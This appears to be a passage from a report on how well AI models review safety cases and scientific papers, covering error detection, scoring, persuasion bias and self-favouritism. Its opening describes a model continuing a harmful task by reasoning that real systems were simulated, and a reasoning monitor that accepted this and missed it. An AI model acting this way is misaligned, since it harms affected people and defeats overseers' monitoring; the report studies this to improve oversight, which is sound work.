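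Reviewers who read the raw evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion. Anthropic's July report attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it could see was simulated. A later experiment showed that this reading was too generous to the model. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task, and that the July report shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

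An AI monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, which are simpler safeguards, would have blocked all three.

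In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs the original model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. The evidence was clear enough, but the story built up around it had made it harder to recognise. A safety case also builds a story around evidence, so an AI reviewer may be harder to mislead if it reads the test records first, writes down what they seem to show, and only then reads the submitter's argument.

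## How do AI reviewers compare with human reviewers of scientific papers?

Scientific papers offer thousands of chances to check whether an AI reviewer was right, while safety documents offer very few. Anthropic's transcript search had four known incidents to find, and Yu and colleagues had four assurance cases with no agreed list of faults. With papers, researchers can compare a model's scores with a whole panel's, because machine-learning conferences such as ICLR publish submissions with several human reviews of each. They can also plant errors in papers, or collect papers that turned out to be wrong, and count how many of the errors a model finds.

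Reviewing a paper is also similar work to reviewing a safety case. The reviewer has to follow a long technical argument, check that the evidence supports each claim and notice what the authors overlooked, which covers most of Kelly's four stages. But the papers in these tests are short, often 20 pages or fewer, whereas a safety case can be hundreds of pages long and keep much of its evidence in other documents. Conferences also consider novelty, which is irrelevant to safety, and they reject most submissions, while a regulator may approve nearly all of them.

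### Errors planted in papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful of the recent tests, reported in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They had language models insert 357 errors into 30 papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Some errors were in the mathematics or the numbers, some misrepresented a cited paper, and some were general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquotes a value, while a blatant one reverses the cited paper's conclusion. The papers all appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have seen the originals.

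Here is the percentage of errors that some of the 12 systems found:

| Reviewer | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical (several models, compulsory checks) | 71 | 77 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61 | 81 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, detailed instructions | 61 | 73 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 61 | 64 | 22 |
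| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools, one-sentence request | 29 | 34 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 12 | 11 | 4 |

Given the same one-sentence request for a referee report, models detected between 11% and 64% of the errors. Instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The same Claude model, with the same tools, found more than twice as many errors when it had detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, it ran no code when given the short request, but wrote 21 scripts to check the numbers when given the detailed instructions. A regulator that has tested one model with one set of instructions therefore knows little about how another combination would perform.

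The citation results are the most relevant to safety cases. Claude could download the cited papers but never did in the astrophysics runs. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, was required to open them, and it found 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical lost this advantage on machine learning papers, probably because the models already knew the literature. A safety case mostly cites internal test reports that no model has seen, so the astrophysics result is more relevant. Whoever sets up an AI reviewer should make it open every cited report, though it may still miss half of the citation errors.

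False alarms were fairly rare on copies without planted errors, where most systems had fewer than 10% of their objections judged clearly false. Mathematical objections were judged false much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These rates don't count ambiguous objections as false. Other language models did most of the judging, and a human checked the detections for only one paper.

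For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting text. GPT-5.5 caught the most errors, 71, and the worst system, a commercial tool, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements that the researchers had registered their plan in advance and had reported every measure they took, and no system's review mentioned that some measures might have gone unreported.

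This is a serious weakness for safety review because a submitter with an embarrassing test result is more likely to omit it than to report it with an arithmetic mistake. SCSC already counts noticing what is missing among the hardest parts of a reviewer's job.

GPT-5.5 also made 512 comments on those ten papers, about 51 per paper, and caught about seven planted errors in each. Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were right. Some surely were, since the original papers had faults of their own, but a human assessor would have to read all 51 comments on a paper to find out which.

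The 71% figure also depends on how hard Litvak made the errors to find. The models found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak wrote subtler ones. Any detection rate on planted errors depends on their difficulty, so it can't be taken as the share of real faults a model would find.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and got almost the same best result, with 71.6% of the errors found. GPT-5.5 achieved this in OpenAIReview, a system that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary of its definitions, assumptions and claims. GPT-5.5 found only 59.8% when it read the whole paper at once. The running summary helped most with faulty reasoning, which often depends on statements several pages apart. This makes the design promising for safety cases, although nobody seems to have tried it on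 one.

### Real errors

Planted errors may differ from the ones scientists make. Most of the benchmarks *Tampered ML* (2026) describes use planted errors, but one, SPOT, uses real errors from papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, which has 91 errors across 83 papers.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that the best model at the time had found 21.1% of the errors. The study then tested newer models on 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 of the mathematics and computer science papers. A single call to one model caught more than half.

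Models have clearly improved, though probably by less than the difference between those two numbers. The older number appears to cover the whole benchmark, including its many duplicated images and other errors in figures, which the newer test left out. A newer model's training data could also have included retraction notices. SPOT also doesn't give a reliable false alarm rate, because it counts any objection that isn't on its list as wrong, even if the objection identifies a real error that nobody had recorded.

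### Are the criticisms any good?

A reviewer who misses a planted error can still make many useful criticisms. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models, which could also open the papers' supplementary files and run their code. The scientists also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

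| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79% | 36% |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in 13 of the best human's. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often important. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human had made, about the same as the 26% that a second human raised. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing any human had written, and the scientists rated 82% of those as correct.

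The comparison may have favoured the models. Each could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the humans had no limit and averaged nearly nine. Kim, Yoon and colleagues call this limit a stricter bar for the AI, but it seems more likely to have helped, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms can leave out weak ones that would lower its percentage score. By count, the best human received far more top-category ratings than GPT-5.2, 544 against 259.

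The ratings were also less reliable than the hours spent on them suggest. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28 because they rated nearly everything correct. Journals eventually published all 82 papers, so the study can't show whether an AI would have stopped a paper that shouldn't be published.

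### Trials at conferences

ICML, a large machine-learning conference, ran the newest large trial in 2026, which tested rules for human reviewers' use of AI, not an AI reviewer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers took papers whose authors would accept either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to reviewers who were banned from using language models. The other 15,191 could go to reviewers who were allowed to use any privacy-compliant model to understand a paper or polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper.

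The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of papers under the AI ban and 26.5% of the rest, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale. Reviews were about 7% longer where the organisers allowed AI.

The trial is weak evidence that AI assistance is harmless, because many reviewers ignored the rules. The organisers randomly assigned reviewers to a group that was banned from using AI or a group that was allowed to use it. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the banned group admitted using a model. In a sample of reviews, a detector of AI text classified 48% of those from the banned group as human-written, compared with 35% of those from the other group. The two groups therefore didn't differ much in their use of AI. The trial also didn't measure whether either group's reviews were accurate.

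For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another AI conference, had GPT-5 review every paper that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) reports that the system produced 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. The system examined each paper in five stages, using a code interpreter to check results and web search to find related work, then criticised and revised its draft. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The AI gave no score or recommendation, and everyone could see which review it had written.

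Authors and reviewers filled in 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors, and higher on five of the eight other criteria. They thought the AI made more technical mistakes of its own and overemphasised minor issues. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 47% thought the AI had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% thought it had overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

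These opinions come from volunteers who knew which review was written by AI. Authors were the most enthusiastic, perhaps because the AI, unlike the human reviewers, couldn't recommend rejection. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so the pilot has no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews improved decisions.

Biswas and colleagues separately tested the system on 783 planted errors. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. Of the planted errors concerning a paper's significance, the stage responsible for significance found 53%, but only 45% appeared in the final review. Barrett's human team also lost a few good points between its first notes and its final report, so a regulator should keep an AI reviewer's working notes as well as its conclusions.

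*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 that used AI to improve human reviews. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent private comments on 18,946 randomly chosen reviews, mostly asking the reviewer to be more specific. About 27% of those reviewers revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

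Nobody checked whether the revised reviews were more accurate. They were about 80 words longer, and the extra length alone may have raised their ratings, as padding did at NeurIPS.

### Scores

Finding faults and giving a score are different skills, and models are noticeably worse at the second. Left to themselves, many of them are too generous. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had models score 7,083 ICLR submissions from 2024 on the conference's ten-point scale and compared the results with the average human score. For DeepSeek-V3.2 they also tried different instructions:

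| Instructions | Average score above the human mean | Rank correlation with humans |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance on being selective | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| Be selective, and choose the lower score when undecided | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Also consider past scores, and usually take off about a point | 0.05 | 0.32 |

Simply changing the instructions removed most of the model's leniency, but the model was hardly any better at telling good papers from bad ones. Taking a point off every score would likewise lower the average but leave the papers in the same order. If an AI's average score matched that of a regulator's experts, the regulator could easily conclude that the AI and the experts agreed about individual documents, when they might hardly agree at all.

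Whether 0.38 is poor depends on how well people do. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes this point about grants, where experts also disagree a lot. For papers, a rough benchmark comes from the mean reliability of journal reviewers, 0.34. If 0.34 of the variation in one person's scores reflects the paper and the other 0.66 is individual, that person's scores should correlate with the average of four other reviewers at about

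0.34 / √(0.34 + 0.66/4) ≈ 0.48.

The variances from NeurIPS 2014 give about 0.60. DeepSeek's ranking of the papers therefore seems to have matched the panel's somewhat less closely than another human reviewer's would have. The comparison is rough because neither benchmark comes from ICLR 2024.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), a newer study, used a different measure and found a result more favorable to AI reviewers. It held out one human reviewer for each of 504 ICLR papers, then compared how close that person and an AI came to the average of the remaining humans. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.88, the held-out humans 0.84, and GPT-5.5 0.81.

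But this measure favors reviewers who give middling scores. Suppose four people give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 8. On average, each is 2 points away from the mean of the other three. A model that gives every paper a 5 without reading it would be only 0.67 points away from those same means, on average. It would do badly on a paper that everyone loved, but a model that always gives the overall average will beat the typical human whenever differences between papers account for less than half of the variation in scores. The reliability of 0.34 is well below that threshold.

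Claude was doing more than this, because its scores also predicted acceptance. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, which is well above chance but far from good enough to base decisions on. GPT-5.5 matched the human scores less closely than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, even though it caught 71 of Litvak's planted errors and Sonnet caught 60. An agency that chose its AI reviewer by agreement with human scores could therefore end up with the one that catches fewer errors.

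Some AI reviewers give mostly middling scores. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that nearly all the scores from one review system, AgentReview, fell between 4 and 6. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that reviews apparently written entirely by a model gave higher scores than human reviews at every level of paper quality, and that these scores were barely higher for better papers. Scores like these would make it hard to spot a bad safety case.

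The number of critical comments an AI reviewer makes may be more informative than its score. Nguyen and colleagues compared strong and weak ICLR and NeurIPS papers, judged by citations, awards and review scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on a weak paper and 16 on a strong one. When a weak paper was paired with a strong one, the weak paper got more comments 83% of the time. Each pair combined papers from opposite ends of the quality range, which made them easier to tell apart. The papers were also from 2021 and 2022, so the model's training data may have shown which ones had become famous.

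There is surprisingly little evidence on how much a score changes from one run to the next, given how easy it is to collect. Qin and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, close to zero, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues ran each model once per paper. Litvak reran the general-purpose models three times and found no new errors. If GPT-5.5 had even a one in ten chance of noticing each of its 29 missed errors on a fresh attempt, three more runs should have found about eight of them. Models therefore seem to keep missing the same errors. Rerunning the same model would make a regulator more confident without improving the review much, at least at the default settings Litvak used.

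### Where AI is already as good, and where nobody knows

Current models are probably better than a typical human reviewer at catching errors that a reader can find and check within a short document. The medical-journal reviewers found about a third of the major errors in their papers, while good AI systems find 60% to 80% of the errors in the papers they are tested on. The errors and fields were different, so the gap could be smaller than it looks. Direct comparisons are rare, but Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier conference experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw, while GPT-4, now several generations old, could identify some of the flaws.

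Models also write criticisms about as useful as a good human reviewer's, as long as someone removes the wrong ones. Even with GPT-4, 31% of the model's comments on *Nature*-family papers overlapped with points that human reviewers had made, which was similar to the overlap between two humans, according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025). Since then, models have improved more at finding errors than at writing useful criticisms.

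AI reviewers are worse at judging which faults matter than at finding them. Participants in the AAAI pilot, the scientists who rated the *Nature* reviews and users of OpenAIReview all complained about nitpicking. A safety reviewer with 51 objections has to work out whether any of them is a reason to refuse approval. None of these studies checked an AI's accept-or-reject decisions against later findings that the paper was right or wrong, so they don't show how often an AI accepts a paper that is wrong.

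They also did not test submissions whose authors had already used the same tools. Before ICML's 2026 deadline, Google's Paper Assistant Tool gave authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour, according to ICML. If the writers of a safety case first check it with the same model the regulator uses, they will fix the faults the model can detect and leave the ones it can't. The model's detection rate on the final document could then be far below 70%, even if nobody has tried to deceive it.

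Two studies with results still to come should reveal more about the quality of reviews than a survey can. NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment* compares reviews written under three conditions, two of which give the reviewer a language model with different amounts of guidance, and has area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which is which. A study at another conference, EMNLP, will assess the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews, according to University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026). Neither study involves the kind of back-and-forth that METR had with Anthropic.

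## Does persuasive writing sway AI reviewers?

Suppose the makers of the level-crossing barrier run 2,400 simulated train approaches and the barrier never lifts early. They could report this in two ways:

- Cautious: "We saw no early lift in 2,400 simulated approaches, which suggests that the barrier may be unlikely to lift in front of a train."
- Confident: "The barrier stayed down in all 2,400 simulated approaches, which clearly shows that it does not lift in front of a train."

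Both sentences report the same evidence, and both make it sound stronger than it is. Even if the simulator is realistic, zero failures in 2,400 independent trials only shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/2,400, or one in 800. At a crossing with 50 trains a day, that rate would allow an early lift every 16 days. A good reviewer would ask for more evidence in both cases, and might mark down the confident version for claiming too much.

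In most framing experiments on models, researchers have a language model rewrite each document in two styles, check that both versions keep the original content, and give them to the reviewer in separate sessions. To measure the bias, they subtract one style's score from the other's for each document and average the results over many documents. Comparing each document with itself cancels out differences in quality between documents, and averaging removes most of the random variation between runs.

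The rewriting is hard to get right, because a word like "may" can change what a sentence claims as well as its tone. A changed verdict also isn't always a mistake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that hard legal questions have no known right answer to check a model's decision against. The same is often true of safety cases, so some of the clearest experiments use answers that researchers know to be wrong.

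### Confident tone and emphasis

For *Style over Substance?*, researchers had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of 504 machine-learning papers. Six models then reviewed both versions and scored them out of 10. All the columns except the last are percentages of papers:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only when confident | Accepted only when cautious | Average gap in points |
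|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |

All six models favoured the confident version, though the gaps look small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would still have accepted about a fifth of the papers only in their confident form. That figure is high partly because Sonnet's average score was almost exactly at the acceptance threshold of 4.5, where a small difference in score can change the decision. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision because they scored nearly every paper well above the threshold.

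The models seem to have penalised caution more than they rewarded confidence. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Adding hedges to the confident text lowered the scores from all three models tested, while adding emphatic words to the cautious text didn't reliably raise them. The cautious versions hedged about nine times as often as the originals, which real engineers seldom do, so the effect in practice is probably smaller. Even a smaller effect would create the wrong incentive, because an engineer who admitted doubt would score lower than one who didn't.

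The same study also compared writing typical of native and non-native English speakers, and found no significant difference in scores. Models therefore don't reward polish of every kind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, looked at which kinds matter by rewriting 120 papers along six dimensions, one at a time and in both directions. These are the average changes from the original score, again out of 10, across five reviewers including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

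| What the rewrite changed | Favourable version | Unfavourable version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on the evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Signposting of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical formality | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Statements about the quality of the work affected scores the most, and fancy vocabulary had no effect. Emphasising the evidence, rather than playing it down, raised the chance of a score of 6 or more by 13 percentage points. Novelty doesn't matter in a safety case, but emphasis on evidence and breadth of claims do. For example, a submitter can describe the same barrier tests as covering "all operational conditions" or "the eleven conditions in Appendix B", and both descriptions may be true.

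Bias doesn't explain all of this. Li and colleagues let the rewriting models reorganise the text and edit tables and captions, so some of the favourable versions may have made the key comparisons easier to find, which a human reviewer might reasonably reward too. The rewriting also wasn't designed to exploit a particular reviewer. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), models rewrote 60 papers to raise their scores, and more scores went up than down for every reviewer tested.

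### Explanations and length

Submitters usually explain why the reader should believe their claims. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about medical scans, charts and other pictures, with and without a short explanation of the answer. The models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plain one. Explanations that used deliberate persuasion techniques, such as threats, misled the models no more often than plain ones.

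The models also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so the explanations might simply have made them more lenient. Cai and colleagues checked this with two quantities from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines tell signals from noise. If W is the rejection rate for wrong answers, R is the rate for right answers, and z converts a rate into units of the normal distribution, then

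discrimination = z(W) − z(R), and strictness = ½ [z(W) + z(R)].

Applied to the average rates, these formulas show that a plain explanation raises discrimination from about 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers strictness from −0.46 to −0.84. The models became much more willing to accept an answer but barely better at telling whether it was right. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a regulator who tested an AI reviewer on a balanced set of good and bad documents could easily overlook the extra false acceptances.

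Persuasive explanations led the models to accept more wrong answers even on easy questions. The models answered these questions correctly 93.2% of the time on their own, but the explanations lowered their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main test, where they rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was swayed on a second set of pictures.

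Length alone may not be the problem. Cai and colleagues also tried adding filler that looked like an explanation but was unrelated to the question, and it made the models slightly more likely to reject. But *Style over Substance?* cites a study by Kousha and Thelwall which found that, in many fields, ChatGPT's ratings of research were more closely associated with length than experts' ratings were. That is a correlation, and longer papers may contain more work. Neither result shows what happens when someone pads a 300-page safety case with relevant but useless detail, which consultants are more likely to do than add irrelevant filler.

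### Authority, layout and order

In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues added persuasive sentences to wrong solutions to maths problems and asked 14 models to grade them from 0 to 5. Claims of authority, such as "A mathematics expert validated this response thoroughly," raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by 3.3% to 6.2% on all six sets of problems, but lowered GPT-4o's scores on five of the six. Saying that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores on all six sets, by 2.6% to 6.5%.

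These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The same is true of a 2024 finding, mentioned by Hwang and colleagues, that fake citations may influence model judges. Crude appeals to authority may have stopped working fairly early, judging by the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A citation that misrepresents a real test report is a more serious risk, since AI reviewers often don't open cited documents.

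Very little of this research covers layout. The signposting result above is one of the closest, and that effect was small. Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that a candidate answer named. Models rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% when the picture also had a box. The box marked the object but gave no reason to think it was the right one. A coloured path through an argument diagram might have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested this.

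Older research found that models comparing two answers were influenced by which came first. Hwang and colleagues dealt with this by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. A regulator reviewing one safety case at a time doesn't have that problem, but it could matter whether the reviewer reads the conclusions before the test records. None of these experiments reordered a document's sections. The best hint is still Anthropic's finding that fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised a real computer system more readily when they saw its outputs without the preceding story.

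### The named author

Who wrote a paper affects how AI reviewers judge it. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) changed the author details on papers and found that AI reviewers consistently and strongly favoured highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication record also had an effect, which could change the decision on borderline papers, and gender had a smaller one. The biases were larger in the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible score than in the scores themselves, so training may have made some of the preference less visible without removing it.

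An AI company's safety documents raise a more unusual problem, because the author, the system under review and the reviewer may all be versions of the same model. Anthropic has tested for this since Claude models began grading transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour. The system card for Mythos Preview describes a test in which a grader scored synthetic transcripts from 0 to 10 for how safely an AI agent behaved. The agent sometimes did something unacceptable, such as expanding its own permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic sometimes told the grader that the agent was Claude and sometimes that it was another company's model, although a small Claude-family model had produced all the transcripts. The test had four variants, depending on whether the grader was told that it was Claude itself and whether it could reason before scoring.

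The results were reassuring for the larger models:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially after a reminder that it was Claude.
- Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four variants.
- Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points.
- An earlier version of Mythos Preview did so by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

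(The limit of 0.2 points that the summary *Section 4b* gave for Mythos Preview is the card's figure for the two Opus models.)

The trend wasn't steadily downward. According to the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.7 had a small but significant bias, as high as 0.4 points in one variant, and Opus 4.8 had no measurable bias. Anthropic rightly says that 0.4 is small on a ten-point scale, though it is as large as Sonnet 4.6's preference for confident writing. A company that relies on Claude as a grader would need to repeat the test for every new model, as Anthropic has been doing.

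By design, the test covers only favouritism based on a label. It doesn't measure whether a grader recognises its own style when the author isn't named, or whether two related models overlook the same faults. A grader could score zero for bias and still approve a bad transcript because it would have behaved the same way.

### Models beside people

The best direct comparison with people is in *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave 22 models the 30 pairs of cancer-trial abstracts from Boutron's experiment on spin and asked them the same questions the clinicians had answered. Spin had raised the clinicians' ratings of the treatment by 0.71 points out of 10, and it raised every model's ratings by more. Three of the models also rated simplified versions of the abstracts. Spin raised those ratings by 2.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.3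 for OpenBioLLM 70B, and the increases for the original abstracts were similar.

When asked directly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell with 97% accuracy whether an abstract contained spin, but spin still swayed its answers about the treatment. A regulator therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer is safe from framing just because it can recognise the framing.

The comparison may exaggerate how easily the models were swayed. The neutral abstracts stated that the treatment was "not more effective" than the alternative, and some of the gap between ratings of the two versions could come from models giving that statement more weight than clinicians did. Suppose a model rates the treatment 2 in the neutral version and 5 in the other, while a clinician gives 4.5 and 5.2. The model has the larger gap, but its rating of the neutral version is more sensible. The models also date from 2024 or earlier,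 and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current ones.

For other features, the measures used for people and models differ too much to tell which are more biased. Padding reviews raised people's ratings of them, while the closest test on models used short filler and found that it slightly lowered ratings. Models may well be more biased toward prestigious institutions than people are, since the study of how country and university prestige affects people found only weak evidence of bias.

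### Why a small shared bias can matter more

Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for confident writing, at 0.4 points, is smaller than the random variation in its scores, which had a standard deviation of 0.49 when the researchers had it review the same paper ten times. Averaging the scores from many runs would make the problem worse, because it would reduce the random variation but not the bias.

Take a borderline safety case that would average 0.2 points below the pass mark if the submitter wrote it cautiously and 0.2 above if the submitter wrote it confidently. Treating the scores as normally distributed, these are the chances that it passes:

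| | One run | Average of 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious version | 34% | 2% |
| Confident version | 66% | 98% |

Averaging 25 runs cuts the noise from 0.49 to about 0.1 but does not change the bias. The outcome then depends almost entirely on writing style, with much less influence from luck than in a single run.

People's biases partly cancel out. Suppose confident writing raises some reviewers' scores by a point and annoys others enough to lower theirs by a point. Each person is more biased than Sonnet, but a panel with equal numbers of both would give the two versions the same average score. The submitter also can't know which kind of reviewer it will get. If the reviewers are copies of one model, whatever sways the model on one document is likely to sway it on the next, and if several regulators use that model, it may work on all of them.

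This advantage of human panels is limited, because people share biases too. The measured effects of spin and padding on people are averages across many readers, so a larger panel would not remove them. A model's bias is easy to measure, because researchers can run hundreds of paired documents through the model in an afternoon, but it is harder to correct. Li and colleagues found that rewriting tended to raise low scores and lower high ones, so a regulator couldn't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount from every confident document's score.

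### Instructions, restatement and smaller questions

Telling the reviewer to ignore presentation is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work very well. Li and colleagues tried a strict prompt that demanded concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average scores fell by 1.36 points, but the reviewers became no fairer, since the score gap between emphasising the evidence and playing it down grew from 0.46 to 0.72. Hwang and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase the bias, because the persuasive language carried over into its reasoning.

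A more promising idea is to restate the argument in neutral form before the reviewer sees it. Both barrier reports would become something like "2,400 simulated approaches, no early lifts, software version 3.1". But the model doing the restating may be swayed too. When Yun and colleagues had models turn the cancer abstracts into plain-language summaries, the summaries of abstracts with spin still made the treatment sound better. This wasn't a fair test of the remedy, because the instructions asked for simple language rather than neutral language, but it does show that rewording alone isn't enough to remove spin.

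None of these studies measured the effect of a restatement designed to be neutral. This would be easy to test by restating both versions of each document and measuring how much of the gap in scores remains. Researchers should also check that the restatement keeps real limits on a claim. For example, "under the conditions tested" looks like a hedge, but deleting it from a safety case could change the claim completely.

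Scoring claim by claim should, in theory, stop a confident summary from influencing how a reviewer judges everything after it. This hasn't been measured directly either, but Cai's experiment suggests that it won't be enough on its own. Each model in that experiment judged a single answer with one short explanation, and the explanation still swayed most of them. Separating the claim from the submitter's case for it may help. When Cai and colleagues merged the answer and the explanation into one piece of text, the explanation's effect on ratings of wrong answers rose from about 0.14 to between 0.20 and 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. An AI reviewer could therefore judge each claim from the evidence first and read the submitter's reasoning afterwards.

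Giving presentation its own score doesn't keep persuasive writing from affecting the other scores. Li's AI reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately, and changing how a paper framed its novelty and evidence affected the soundness and contribution scores more than the presentation score. The models seem to have treated confident writing as a sign of good science.

Hiding the author removes any effect of the name itself. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes a suitable experiment for measuring that effect, which pairs identical texts with invented authors of randomly varied prestige under blind and non-blind conditions. But blinding doesn't remove the effect of tone, since all the papers in the two large rewriting studies were already anonymous. Blinding a safety case is also hard, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies and a description of the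 model's tests would often identify the developer. A regulator that wants to take the submitter's record into account could let the AI reviewer judge the argument without the name, then supply the record separately, including any past incidents.

### Forming a view before reading the argument

Reviewers could help counter the confirmation bias that worried Leveson and Haddon-Cave by deciding what could go wrong before reading the submitter's argument that it won't. Barrett's team did part of this by working out for itself how Gemini might cause harm, but its members had already read the safety case.

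Cai and colleagues tested a small version of this remedy by telling ten models to answer each question themselves before judging the submitted answer. When persuasive explanations were present, this increased the models' rejection of wrong answers by 13% in relative terms. A blunter instruction to judge conservatively increased it by 25%. These gains are modest, since a 13% increase would raise a rejection rate of 30% to only about 34%. They also varied a lot between models, with the conservative instruction raising one model's rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points and lowering another's by 1.0.

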